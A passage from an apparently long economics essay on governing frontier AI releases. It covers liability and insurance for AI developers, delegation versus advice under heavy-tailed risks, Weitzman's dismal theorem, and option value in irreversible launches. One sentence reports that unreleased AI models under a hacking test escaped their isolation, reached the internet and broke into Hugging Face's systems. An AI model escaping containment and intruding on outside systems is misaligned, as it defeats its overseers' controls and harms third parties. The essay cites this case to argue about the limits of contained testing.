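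With posted capital, by contrast, the owners put up new money that they forfeit if the company crosses the limit. If this raises k from 0.4 to 0.6, the board can raise the cap to 0.6, and its expected payoff rises from 0.32 to 0.42. Locking up money that the company already stood to lose does not raise k, but it stops the owners from paying that money out to themselves first.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, studied a rule that bars anyone with assets below a set level from an activity. The rule keeps out the people with the least to lose, who would take the least care, but doesn't make anyone else more careful. The best minimum is below the full harm, because a higher one excludes people whose activity is worth more than the harm it is expected to cause.

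Compulsory insurance can strengthen the incentive to prevent accidents. In one of Shavell's examples, a person with $100,000 has a one percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the expected liability is $1,000. With $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000. Reducing the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point saves an uninsured person $100 in expected liability, but saves an insured person $500 in premium if the insurer adjusts the premium to reflect the improvement.

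This works only if the insurer can observe how careful the customer is. Otherwise the cover reduces what the customer can lose without rewarding care. In the safe-limit example, if an insurer sees the width of the release but not the limit, and covers the officer's whole loss, k and the best cap both drop to zero. An insurer who can see the limit, and charges the full expected cost of crossing it, raises k to the amount insured. Insurance therefore allows the officer more discretion only if the insurer learns much of what the officer knows. An insurer who runs separate tests also provides the second reading that lowers ε.

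### Whether AI developers have enough to lose

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked whether AI companies could pay a court judgment of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Many of the startups plausibly could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise money from investors whose reaction was hard to predict. These assessments are based on finances from mid-2025 and go out of date quickly for companies growing this fast.

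Trout, who works for an AI insurer, concluded that limited assets were not the main problem. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. They are racing for a market they consider enormously valuable, and some startups fear falling behind more than they fear a rare disaster. In the example, the race lowers k by raising the gain from going further. Trout's remedy is compulsory cover for catastrophes only, preferably from a mutual insurer owned by the developers. Such an insurer would not have to choose between spending on safety and spending on capability.

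The $20 billion test measures what insurers can pay, but a catastrophe could cost far more. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, compares the worst cases with COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Even the largest companies and their insurers could not pay damages of that size. Weil still wants compulsory liability insurance for the harms that private capital can cover, arguing that precautions against them, such as tighter containment during tests, also make the largest disasters less likely. This argument is plausible for large accidents that start in similar ways to smaller ones. It is weaker for a danger that appears only beyond some threshold, since experience below the threshold may reveal little about where it lies.

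For larger losses, Weil suggests making every developer pay a share when any one of them causes a catastrophe. American nuclear operators already work under such a rule. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes its three layers: insurers cover about the first $500 million, the industry collectively covers about $13 billion, and the government backs the rest. The paper also considers catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds put up the whole sum in advance, so they cannot default, but this makes the cover expensive.

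These layers affect k differently. A government guarantee compensates victims but adds nothing to the developer's stake unless the developer pays a risk-based fee for it. Shared liability takes nothing more from a company that is already bankrupt, but it gives other developers a reason to police a reckless rival, which they might notice sooner than a regulator would.

The insurance market is some way from providing this. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI's cover reportedly stops at about $300 million, and specialist AI policies at $25–50 million. State regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. The report also cites a finding by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that insurers cannot properly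 evaluate frontier models, partly because developers restrict access. If so, Shavell's condition for insurance to improve care does not hold.

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that the market will fix this by itself. According to CSIS's summary of their argument, cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, required little security, and often reimbursed ransom payments. Companies mostly bought that insurance by choice and against smaller losses, so the evidence doesn't rule out that a well-designed insurance requirement could work. But it suggests that requiring cover would achieve little unless insurers could also inspect the systems.

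Insurance also needs liability behind it, as Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, because a company that owes nothing for a harm has nothing to insure. Policy has not moved consistently toward greater liability. California's 2025 AI safety law limits its fines to $1 million, which adds almost nothing to a large developer's stake. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposes protecting certified developers from tort claims over harm from users' misuse. That would lower k for those harms and give developers less reason to prevent unsafe releases, so the certifier would have to detect them.

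Relying too heavily on liability could also leave the people it is meant to protect worse off. Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that making developers pay regardless of fault could raise these people's insurance costs by more than the added safety is worth to them.

Testing can reduce the need for a large stake. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, found that compulsory testing was not enough by itself, but that combining it with liability came close to the best possible outcome if tests were cheap, even when developers could not pay for all the harm. In the 2026 version, they add that a tax on expected harm fails because the regulator cannot see how dangerous developers believe their systems are. They propose that the regulator either allow immediate release or require a contained trial, then use the trial's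 results to approve or withdraw the system.

A contained trial is safe only if the containment works. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models undergoing a hacking test found a flaw in the software that was supposed to isolate them, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

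## Heavy tails and the choice between taking advice and handing over the decision

In the examples so far, the state lay between 0 and 1, so no system could turn out very different from what the board expected. The board also let its officer make the final choice, within limits. It could instead ask for advice and decide for itself. Which arrangement works better depends partly on how often extreme states occur.

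Deimen and Szalay (2024), in *Communication in the Shadow of Catastrophe*, compare taking advice with handing over the decision completely. To illustrate their model, suppose an AI company has planned a training run, with a budget and precautions that suit the conditions it expects. The state θ, which has mean zero and variance σ², is how far the real conditions depart from the expected ones. The action y is how far the company changes the plan, so here a higher action means a bigger response, not a riskier release. The company's safety lead sees θ, but the board does not.

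The lead only wants the response y to fit the conditions θ, so the lead's loss is (y−θ)². The board shares that loss, but it also bears the delay and expense of the change, which add γy². The lead's ideal response is therefore y = θ, and the board's is y = θ/(1+γ). They agree when everything goes as planned (θ = 0), and the gap between them, γθ/(1+γ), widens as conditions depart further from the plan.

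The board's average cost is easy to work out in three cases:

- If the lead decides, y = θ. The response fits perfectly and the board pays γθ² for it, or **γσ²** on average.
- If the board knows θ, it chooses θ/(1+γ). The misfit costs γ²θ²/(1+γ)² and the change costs γθ²/(1+γ)². These add up to γθ²/(1+γ), or **γσ²/(1+γ)** on average.
- If the board never changes the plan, it loses θ², or **σ²** on average.

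With γ = 0.25, the board wants 80 percent of the change that the lead wants. The board's loss is 0.25σ² if it hands over the decision, 0.2σ² if it has full information, and σ² if it sticks to the plan. Handing over the decision is therefore only slightly worse for the board than having full information itself. Once γ reaches 1, the board does at least as well by ignoring the lead and sticking to the plan as by handing over the decision.

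The board bears these costs. Outsiders who would suffer from a bad response but don't pay for the change would want the lead to decide, whatever the value of γ.

### How much of the advice gets through

If the board believed the lead's reports, the lead would exaggerate. With γ = 0.25 and θ = 1, a truthful report would lead the board to choose a response of 0.8, but the lead could get the response of 1 it wants by reporting 1.25. The board knows this, so it discounts the lead's reports. Economists call such messages *cheap talk* because sending them carries no penalty and the listener cannot check them.

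The lead can still convey some information, but only in broad categories. Suppose θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. In the most informative version of this conversation, the lead sends one message for every θ from 0.38 to 1, another for every θ from 0.15 to 0.38, and so on, with categories that narrow toward zero. The categories for negative θ mirror these. After the top message, the board's best guess is 0.69, so it changes the plan by 0.55. After the next message down, it changes the plan by 0.21. A lead who sees θ = 0.38 is indifferent between the two responses because both miss 0.38 by the same amount, and a lead who sees anything higher prefers the top message.

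Advice is therefore precise about small departures from the plan and vague about large ones. When θ = 1, the board changes the plan by only 0.55, although it would want to change it by 0.8 if it knew the truth.

If advice conveys a share ℓ of the variance of the state, the board loses (1 − ℓ/(1+γ))σ². In this example ℓ is 0.9375, so the board loses 0.25σ² because the advice is vague, the same amount it would lose from the lead's overreaction if it handed over the decision.

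Wouter Dessein compared the two arrangements in 2002 for an expert whose bias is the same in every state. According to Deimen and Szalay, he found that a principal should hand over the decision whenever interests are close enough for advice to have any influence. In their own model, the disagreement can grow without limit, so the shape of the distribution matters.

### More variance or a heavier tail

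A riskier environment does not by itself strengthen the case for a handover. Suppose every departure from the plan doubles in size. The categories of advice double in width, the responses double, and every squared loss rises fourfold, including the loss from a handover. Whichever arrangement was better before is still better, so a company that merely does more of the same kind of work has no reason to change who decides.

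When the tail gets heavier but the variance stays the same, very small and very large departures become more common and middling ones rarer. The expected loss from a handover stays at γσ², because it depends only on the variance. Advice gets worse, because more of the variance comes from extreme states, about which the lead can say little that the board will believe.

Under the Laplace distribution, which looks like two exponential curves back to back, a departure of more than five standard deviations happens about once in 1,200 cases, compared with once in 1.7 million under a bell curve. With γ = 0.25, the top category of advice starts at only about 0.8 standard deviations. The board responds to advice in that category with a change of about 1.2 standard deviations, whether the true departure is one or five. When it is five, the board's loss is about 14.7σ², compared with 6.25σ² under a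 handover.

Deimen and Szalay solve the problem exactly for a family called the two-sided *generalised Pareto* distributions. A shape parameter δ sets how heavy the tail is, from −1 for the uniform distribution, through −1/2 for a triangular one, to the Laplace distribution as δ approaches 0. In terms of γ, their result is that the board should hand over the decision if

γ < 1 / (2(1−δ))

The threshold doubles from 0.25 to 0.5 as the tail gets heavier. The loss from taking advice is also bounded for the bell curve, which lies outside this family.

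| Distribution of the state | Cost of advice, γ = 0.25 | Cost of advice, γ = 0.45 | Hand over if γ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Triangular | 0.273 | 0.403 | 0.33 |
| Bell curve | at most 0.317 | at most 0.437 | a threshold no higher than 0.42 |
| Laplace | 0.333 | 0.474 | 0.50 |
| *Cost of handing over, any of these* | *0.250* | *0.450* | |

(Costs are multiples of σ², and advice is as informative as it can be.)

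At γ = 0.45, the board should take advice if departures follow a bell curve but hand over the decision if they follow a Laplace distribution. This holds whether or not the two distributions have the same variance.

The paper extends part of this to tails heavier than the Laplace. When two distributions have the same finite variance, but one has a tail thinner than exponential and the other has a heavier tail, advice is worth less under the heavier tail. The proof requires the expert and the decision-maker to disagree by more than a certain amount, although any disagreement is enough for the family in the table.

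### Deepwater Horizon

Deimen and Szalay illustrate their model with the Deepwater Horizon disaster. In 2010, the oil company BP was drilling the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, under 5,000 feet of water and 13,000 feet into the rock. The well blew out and the rig exploded, killing 11 people. About four million barrels of oil escaped.

In the model, BP is the decision-maker and its contractors are the experts. BP had set aside money and time for a particular procedure, and every change meant a costly delay. The contractors suggested significant changes, but BP stayed close to its original plan. For example, it installed six centralizers instead of 16. (A centralizer keeps the pipe in the middle of the hole so that the cement around it seals evenly.) The national commission that investigated the accident traced most of the errors to "underlying failures of management and communication".

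Deepwater wells supplied about 4 percent of the Gulf's oil in 1990 and 80 percent in 2009. The extreme pressures in deep water made the tail of the distribution heavier, meaning that very unusual conditions became disproportionately more likely, whereas drilling more wells of the familiar kind would only have raised the variance. In the model, a company should let its experts decide after a change of this kind.

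The paper does not claim that its model describes the case adequately, only that it illustrates some of the forces at work. We cannot tell from one accident whether BP's way of taking advice failed because of the heavier tail or would have been a bad arrangement in shallow water too. The contractors also had commercial interests, whereas the expert in the model cares only about the right response.

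*Communication in the shadow of catastrophe* (Deimen and Szalay, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, also compares the worst cases of the two arrangements. Both do worst in the most extreme state, where the two sides disagree most. But advice is so vague there that it often does worse than a handover, even when it is better on average. For example, with γ = 0.3 and a uniform state, the average loss is 0.286σ² with advice and 0.3σ² with a handover. In the most extreme state, the loss is 0.935σ² with advice and 0.9σ² with a handover. A board that will have to explain a disaster afterwards may therefore prefer a handover even when advice has the lower average loss.

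There is some evidence on how real firms respond to risk, but it concerns volatility in general. In a 2021 paper, Dessein and colleagues found that firms facing more volatile local conditions decentralise more only when their units have little need to coordinate. This finding does not test the model's prediction about heavy tails.

### What a cap would add

The paper compares advice only with unlimited freedom for the expert. Deimen and Szalay chose this comparison because they knew of no case of anyone limiting experts who were trying to prevent a catastrophe. They note that the best delegation set would always do better than advice, since the board could permit exactly the responses that advice would have produced. They leave open how a simple range of permitted responses would compare.

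In an example with γ = 0.25, the rule from the textbook case still applies, so a limit should equal the board's own average ideal in the states where it binds. If θ is uniform between −1 and 1, the best range runs from −2/3 to 2/3. The board's loss is then 0.222σ², compared with 0.25σ² under either advice or complete freedom.

Under the Laplace distribution, the best limits are at 2.8 standard deviations instead of 1.2. They bind in fewer than 2 percent of cases and reduce the loss only from 0.25σ² to 0.245σ².

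With a still heavier tail, the best range may have no limits. In a *power-law* or Pareto tail with index k, the chance of exceeding x falls in proportion to 1/xᵏ, so a lower index means a heavier tail. If the index is 3, states beyond any high limit c average 1.5c. The board would like 80 percent of that, or 1.2c, which is above the limit, so it gains by raising the limit, however high it already is. With γ = 0.25, this happens whenever the index is below 5.

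Heavy tails favor giving the delegate more discretion here, but only because the delegate wants a bigger response to danger than the principal does. The release officer from the earlier sections may well want a smaller one, if delays hurt the officer more than they hurt the public. Such an officer underreacts most in the most extreme states, so Deimen and Szalay's result gives no reason to let the officer decide.

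The model also relies on squared losses, so it does not cover a sharp safe limit like the one in the previous section.

### When the expert chooses what to investigate

The safety lead in this model learns θ automatically. Deimen and Szalay (2019), in *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, study an expert who decides what to learn, and they reach the opposite ranking. Their model has two unknowns, the best action for the expert and the best action for the decision-maker, which are related but not the same.

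An expert who will make the decision finds out only what is best for the expert, while one who will only give advice has to worry that the decision-maker will discount it. In slides for a follow-up paper, *Information, Authority, and Communication in Organizations* (2019), Deimen and Szalay explain that this discounting hurts the expert especially when the tails are heavy. The expert therefore prefers to gather information that is equally useful to both sides. The expert then has no reason to exaggerate, so the decision-maker can believe the advice. In problems where this happens, taking advice is better than handing over the decision.

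A heavy tail that ruins advice from an expert with fixed information can thus give an expert who picks the questions a reason to pick them well. If a regulation or a standard test suite fixes what the safety team measures, the 2024 result is more relevant. If the team decides which dangers to investigate, it may produce more useful research when the board keeps the decision. A board could get some of the benefits of both arrangements by specifying the tests itself and letting the team decide how to respond to the results.

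### Losses with no finite average

These comparisons all require a finite variance. If the tail index of the state is 2 or less, σ² is infinite, and so is the average loss under advice, under a handover and even under full information. The board can still rank some arrangements state by state. With γ = 0.25, the loss from a handover is a quarter of the loss from sticking to the plan in every state where the two differ, so the handover is better even when the averages are infinite. Most choices about discretion can't be ranked this way, because a wider delegation set brings gains in some states and disasters in others.

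In another example with invented figures, the board is choosing between two delegation sets. The officer's choices bring an average benefit of 1 and a 1 percent chance of catastrophe under the narrow set, and an average benefit of 2 and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe under the wide set. A catastrophe causes a loss of at least 1, and the chance that the loss exceeds x is 1/xᵏ. To keep the average loss finite, the board counts every loss above some ceiling M as M.

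| Tail index k | Ceiling M | Average loss in a catastrophe | Expected payoff, narrow set | Expected payoff, wide set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.98 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 0.98 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 7.9 | 0.92 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 14.8 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 62 | 0.38 | −4.2 |
| 1/2 | 1,000,000 | 1,999 | −19 | −198 |

With an index of 2, the ceiling hardly matters and the wide set is clearly better. With an index of 1, the average loss is 1 + ln M, which grows without limit as the ceiling M rises, so the wide set is better than the narrow one only if the ceiling is below about 25,000. With an index of 1/2, the narrow set is better than the wide one at both ceilings, but at the higher ceiling the board would do even better by permitting nothing.

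If the board removes the ceiling and the index is 1 or less, both sets have an expected payoff of minus infinity, as does a set with a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. The board can then use expected loss only to distinguish options that carry some risk from options that carry none. If doing nothing also carries a risk, perhaps because a rival company goes ahead, the board cannot use expected loss to rank any of the options.

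The board might try to avoid this by raising M step by step and seeing which set ranks higher in the end. This method always favours the set with the lower chance of catastrophe, however small the difference and however large the benefit lost by choosing it.

The cap from the safe-limit example still works if the officer's tests are never wrong, because it then prevents every catastrophe. If the tests can ever be wrong, an infinite expected loss rules out delegating anything.

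### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman gave a general reason to expect something like such tails. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he argued that they can come from ignorance, even when the underlying process has a thin tail.

The argument concerns future consumption, net of all damage from climate change. Suppose the logarithm of consumption follows a bell curve whose width people must estimate from a limited number of observations, n. Because the true width might be greater than the estimate, they should assign more probability to extreme outcomes than any single bell curve would. Their forecast then follows a *Student-t* distribution, which resembles a bell curve in the middle but has a power-law tail. The index of the tail is n + k, where k now measures how much they knew beforehand.

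More data raises the index and makes the tail thinner, but the average value of an extra unit of consumption remains infinite for any finite amount of data. The tail is in the *logarithm* of consumption, and as that logarithm falls, the value of an extra unit rises exponentially, faster than the probability falls. Suppose n + k is 10 and people have a relative risk aversion of 2, a common estimate. A fall of 20 in the logarithm is about 1,000 times less likely than a fall of 10, but an extra unit of consumption is worth about 500 million times more after the larger fall.

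Weitzman makes the infinite result finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which people die, and tying it to how much they would pay to avoid a small risk of death. V measures this willingness to pay in multiples of consumption. If V is 100, a person would give up 1 percent of consumption to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. V might be much larger for a whole civilisation.

The *dismal theorem* then states that, for any given n and k, the amount people would give up today for one more guaranteed unit of consumption in the future grows without limit as V grows. Three assumptions drive the result:

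- People's relative risk aversion stays above some positive number, even at very low levels of consumption.
- They do not know the scale of the uncertainty, and they learn about it only from a finite number of observations. Their prior beliefs rule out no scale, and give large ones a probability that shrinks only as a power of the scale.
- Nothing they know beforehand puts a believable limit on the damage.

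Uncertainty about the original distribution's scale can produce a heavy tail even if that distribution is not a bell curve and has a strict lower limit.

The answer is hard to use in practice because it depends on V, and nobody can say with any confidence which value of V is right for a civilisation. Weitzman calculated that, with V at 1,000 and a risk aversion of 2, people should be willing to give up 83 percent of their consumption to remove a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends life. The same formula gives 33 percent with V at 100 and 98 percent with V at 10,000.

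Weitzman considered the theorem most relevant to climate change. From 22 scientific studies and an allowance for further releases of greenhouse gases, he very roughly estimated a 5 percent chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1 percent chance of warming above 20°C. He also listed a handful of other possible disasters, including pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems". He felt that climate change was the most critical of these, but acknowledged that this was perhaps "little more than raw intuition".

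The paper's reasons for its ranking of disasters are more useful than the ranking itself. Asteroids worried Weitzman less because astronomers know a good deal about their orbits and past collisions, so they have many observations to work from. Climate change is a first experiment with no comparable record. By that test, a new kind of AI system looks more like climate change than like an asteroid, at least until companies have a long history of similar systems to learn from.

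### How other economists replied

William Nordhaus, who built one of the standard economic models of climate change, agreed in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the choice of probability distribution matters a great deal. But he concluded that the theorem needs special conditions that many uncertain situations do not meet. A board can ask whether each condition holds in its own case. For example, if a system runs on a closed network and can damage only that network, the loss has a known ceiling.

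Weitzman's paper already contained an answer to critics who would simply rule out infinities. Cutting off the tail or putting a floor under consumption makes the result finite, but its size then depends on where the analyst sets the cut or the floor. Moving that limit further out makes little difference when the tail is thin, but it can change the recommendation when the tail is fat, as raising M did in the table.

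In the same 2011 symposium as Weitzman (2011), the economist Robert Pindyck challenged the assumption about risk aversion, arguing that it makes little sense for the value of an extra unit of consumption to rise without limit. If that value has a ceiling, its average is finite even with a fat tail, and a thin-tailed risk can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. Suppose one danger has a 10 percent chance of causing a loss of 8, and another has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The second is worse, with an average loss of 5 compared with 0.8. If no loss can count for more than 10, the second danger's average falls to 0.05 and the first is worse.

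A related objection is that the usual utility function can produce an infinite expected loss even without fat tails. With a risk aversion of 2, utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero, so any positive chance of zero consumption makes average utility minus infinity. Economists chose that function because it describes ordinary gains and losses conveniently, and nobody has observed how people value outcomes near zero consumption. The function also treats the end of a civilisation as a case of extreme poverty, which leaves out the question of how to value people who would never be born.

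These objections weaken the claim that society should pay almost anything to avoid a fat-tailed risk, but they do much less to restore confidence in a precise answer. A bounded utility function gives a finite result, but someone still has to choose the bound. Weitzman (2011) was therefore "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the technical details that much of the debate had centred on.

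### Three ways to get a ranking back

A board that faces such a tail can still choose a delegation set, but it has to add something to expected loss.

The board can set a maximum loss, which lets it calculate averages again. For a company the maximum might be everything it owns, and for the public it might be the loss of everyone alive. But in the middle rows of the table, the decision depends on whether the maximum is above or below 25,000. A low maximum also makes the board act like a company that cannot pay for the harm it does. The board treats a loss at the maximum the same as one a thousand times larger, so it will accept a small benefit in return for making the worst disasters much worse. If the board uses this method, it should at least recalculate with a much higher maximum and see whether the decision changes.

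The board can limit the chance of catastrophe and choose the most beneficial set that stays within the limit. It then doesn't need to estimate how bad the catastrophe would be. But this rule treats two sets with the same chance of catastrophe as equally safe, even if one risks a local accident and the other a global one. The board also needs to estimate a very small probability, and Weitzman's argument applies to that estimate too.

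The board can instead judge each set by its worst case and ignore probabilities. If every set that permits a release could end in the same total loss, this rule gives the board no way to choose among them. If only the narrowest set avoids that loss, the board has to adopt it, even when the danger is extremely remote and the benefits of a wider release are large.

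## A single launch that cannot be undone

In the examples so far, someone made a single choice about how far to go, but a board can also choose when to launch. If nobody can reverse a launch, delaying it has a value that an ordinary cost-benefit comparison leaves out. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, identified this value for natural environments, and the economist Claude Henry reached the same conclusion that year. Because building on wild land rules out every later choice about it, waiting lets people learn more about what the land is worth before they decide.

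The same reasoning applies to a launch. In an example with invented figures, a launch gains 1 with probability 0.95 and otherwise loses 10. The board will learn in the next period whether a launch would gain or lose, even if it does not launch. Its discount factor is 0.9, so a gain in the next period counts for 90 percent of the same gain today.

- Launching now is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = **0.45** on average.
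- A board that waits will launch only if the news is good, which is worth 0.9 × 0.95 = **0.855**.

The board should wait, even though launching now has a positive expected value. This conclusion depends on the launch being irreversible. If the company could withdraw a bad launch after losing only 1, launching now would be worth 0.90, more than waiting is worth. With these probabilities, waiting is better whenever a bad launch would lose more than 1.9.

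### Two measures of the value of waiting

Economists use two measures of what waiting adds, and Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows how they differ.

The *quasi-option value*, a concept from Arrow, Fisher and Henry, is the value of the information to a board that has already decided to wait. If this board learned nothing, it would still launch in the next period, for a value of 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405. Learning the truth raises that to 0.855, so the information is worth 0.45.

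The second measure is the net gain over launching now, which is 0.855 − 0.45 = 0.405. Traeger calls it the Dixit–Pindyck option value, after Dixit and Pindyck's well-known book on investment. It is smaller than the value of the information because it subtracts the 0.045 lost to delay.

Confusing the two can lead to a wrong decision. In this example, the information and launching now both happen to be worth 0.45, so a board that compared only those two numbers would think waiting and launching now were equally good. It would have overlooked the value of still being able to launch later. Traeger's rule adds the value of a later launch without any learning (0.405) to the value of the information (0.45), and compares the total of 0.855 with the 0.45 from launching now.

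### When the prospect of learning does not favour caution

According to Henry's *irreversibility effect*, people who expect to learn more before making later choices should commit themselves less today. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) found strong support for this in their subjects' choices.

Epstein (1980) proved in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* that the effect always holds for an all-or-nothing choice. A board that launches now cannot use later information, so better information does not change the value of launching and can only raise the value of waiting. If waiting was already the better choice, the prospect of better information cannot reverse that.

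Waiting is not always right. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, points out that uncertainty and irreversibility matter in this way only if there is an opportunity to learn. The information must also be able to change the decision. In the launch example, the board should launch if the chance of the loss is below 1 in 11. Suppose further tests could only move its estimate from 5 percent to either 3 or 7 percent. The board would launch in both cases, so the tests would have no value and the delay would lose 0.045. But a test that caught one dangerous system in ten, without false alarms, would be enough to make up for the delay.

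Sometimes people can learn only by committing themselves. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that the irreversibility effect can then disappear, and gives the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. If only real use can reveal whether an AI system is dangerous, the board in the launch example gains nothing by waiting and should launch now. A small release might be better still, but only if the company can scale the launch in steps.

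The effect can also fail when the commitment is a matter of degree. In one of Epstein's models, a person divides their wealth between three periods and will learn something about investment returns before deciding how much to save in the second. They cannot recover money spent in the first. The prospect of better information gives them a reason to save more, so that they can use the information, but it also improves their future, which gives them a reason to spend more now. If their relative risk aversion is above 1, the second reason is stronger and they save less in the first period. Weitzman's calculations in the previous section used a relative risk aversion of 2.

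In Epstein's other example, a firm must order machines before it learns the price of its product, but hires workers afterwards. If workers are a poor substitute for machines, the prospect of better information about the price can lead the firm to order more machines. A large stock of machines is more valuable when the firm can hire many workers to run them if the price is high and few if it is low.

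Later work disagrees about how common such exceptions are. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need changing when development can be partial. None of this affects a single launch that either happens or does not.

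### An officer who already knows when to launch

So far, the board has learned by waiting. But its release officer may already know more than the board and may want to launch at a different time. *Timing Decisions in Organizations* (Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko, 2016) studies what a principal should do in this position.

In their model, a principal can carry out a project once, at any time, and cannot reverse it. At time t the project is worth

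θX(t) − I

Here X(t) describes market conditions, which everyone can see and which move at random around a trend. I is the cost. The state θ is the quality of the project, which the delegate knows from the start and the principal doesn't. All qualities between some lowest value and 1 are equally likely. In the paper's example, an oil company decides when to drill, X is the oil price, and θ is the amount of oil in the well, which only the regional manager knows.

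The delegate's payoff is θX(t) − I + b. If b is positive, the project seems cheaper to the delegate than to the principal, so the delegate wants to act earlier and is called *early-biased*. If b is negative, the delegate wants to act later and is called *late-biased*. The results are the same if the parties differ in patience instead, with an impatient delegate counting as early-biased.

A principal who knew θ would act as soon as X reached mI/θ, while the delegate prefers to act at m(I−b)/θ. The multiplier m is above 1 because waiting is valuable here too. It rises with the market's volatility and growth, and falls with the discount rate. With the figures Grenadier and colleagues use for their graphs, m is about 1.9, so the principal would wait until the project was worth nearly twice its cost. If I = 1, b = −0.25 and θ = 0.5, the principal wants to act when X reaches 3.8 and the delegate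 when it reaches 4.8.

If the principal can make a binding promise, the best rule of this kind again lets the delegate choose any time within an interval. A delegate biased toward launching early may choose any time after X first reaches m(I+b), while one biased toward launching late may choose any time up to a deadline. When the bias is large relative to the cost, the principal should ignore the delegate.

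The case is harder when the principal cannot make such a promise. This principal can ask for advice as often as they like, but will always do whatever seems best at that moment.

### Why the direction of the bias matters

The paper's appendix illustrates this with a simpler example. If one unit of the example's time scale is eight months, the best launch date is equally likely to fall anywhere between month 8 and month 16. Only the officer knows that date. The board's loss is the square of the number of months between the actual launch and the best date.

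Suppose first that the officer is late-biased and wants to launch one month after the best date. The officer says "wait" until their preferred date, then says "launch".

1. In month 12, the officer says "launch". The board can work out that the best date was month 11.
2. The board would like to go back to month 11, but it can't. Any further delay would add to its loss, so it launches at once.
3. The officer therefore gets exactly the date they want, and has no reason to speak earlier or later.
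4. The board is willing to wait for this advice, because following it costs only a month's delay and guessing would usually be worse. This changes in month 15. If the officer is still saying "wait", the best date must lie between months 14 and 16. The average of those dates is month 15, so the board launches without a recommendation.

The board learns the exact best date whenever it falls before month 14, though always a month too late to use it fully.

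Now suppose the officer wants to launch one month before the best date. If the officer followed the same strategy and said "launch" in month 11, the board would work out that the best date was month 12 and wait another month. Knowing this, the officer would say "launch" even earlier, just as the safety lead in the previous section would exaggerate, so the board could no longer rely on the officer for exact advice.

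The early-biased officer can credibly reveal only whether the best date falls before or after month 14. The board then launches in month 11 or month 15, respectively.

Repeated advice is what makes the late-biased officer so useful. In a single conversation at the start, that officer could reveal only whether the best date falls before or after month 10. The board would then launch in month 9 or month 13, because it would still be free to choose the best date for what it had heard. (The paper's appendix attaches these two ways of dividing the dates to the wrong officers, but this does not affect its argument.)

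The board's average losses in this example are:

| Arrangement | Late-biased officer | Early-biased officer |
|---|---|---|
| Board ignores the officer | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| One conversation at the start | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Repeated advice, board keeps authority | 0.83 | 2.33 |
| Officer decides from the start | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best rule with a binding promise | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Grenadier and colleagues prove the same contrast in the full model. If the delegate is late-biased, there is always an equilibrium in which repeated advice achieves the best rule, even though the principal has promised nothing. If the delegate is early-biased, no such equilibrium exists unless the bias is so large that the best rule is to ignore the delegate. When the lowest possible quality is zero, repeated advice from an early-biased delegate is no better than a single conversation.

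The result for late-biased delegates shows that good communication is possible, though not guaranteed, because there are also equilibria in which the principal learns less or nothing. But when the lowest quality is zero and the bias is not too large, both sides do better in the fully informative equilibrium than in any other equilibrium of the type the paper studies, so they have a reason to settle on it.

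### When handing over the decision helps

If the officer is late-biased, the board gains nothing by handing over the decision. In the example, a complete handover raises the board's loss from 0.83 to 1.00, because the board can no longer launch in month 15 without a recommendation. By contrast, Dessein found that for decisions without a time dimension, a small enough bias in either direction favours a handover.

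If the officer is biased toward launching early, handing over authority from the start is better than asking for advice, as long as the bias is small. The board can do better still by choosing when to hand over. In the example, it should keep authority until month 9 and then let the officer decide. If the best date is before month 10, the officer launches immediately. Otherwise the officer waits until a month before the best date. The board's loss falls to 0.83, the same as under the best rule. The board must give up authority for good, because if it could take it back, it would want to delay every launch the officer chose.

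In an earlier draft, *Timing Decisions in Organizations* (Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko, 2015), advice from a delegate biased toward acting early becomes less informative when the market is more volatile or growing faster, or when interest rates are lower. These conditions make waiting more valuable to the principal, who is then more tempted to overrule a recommendation to act. In the draft's numerical example, handing over the decision works better than taking advice when waiting is valuable enough.

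In the draft, a principal can also pay a late-biased delegate a bonus for acting, but the bonus costs more than the earlier action is worth unless the bias is large. With the numbers used in the paper's graphs, the best bonus is zero until the bias exceeds about 92 percent of the project's cost.

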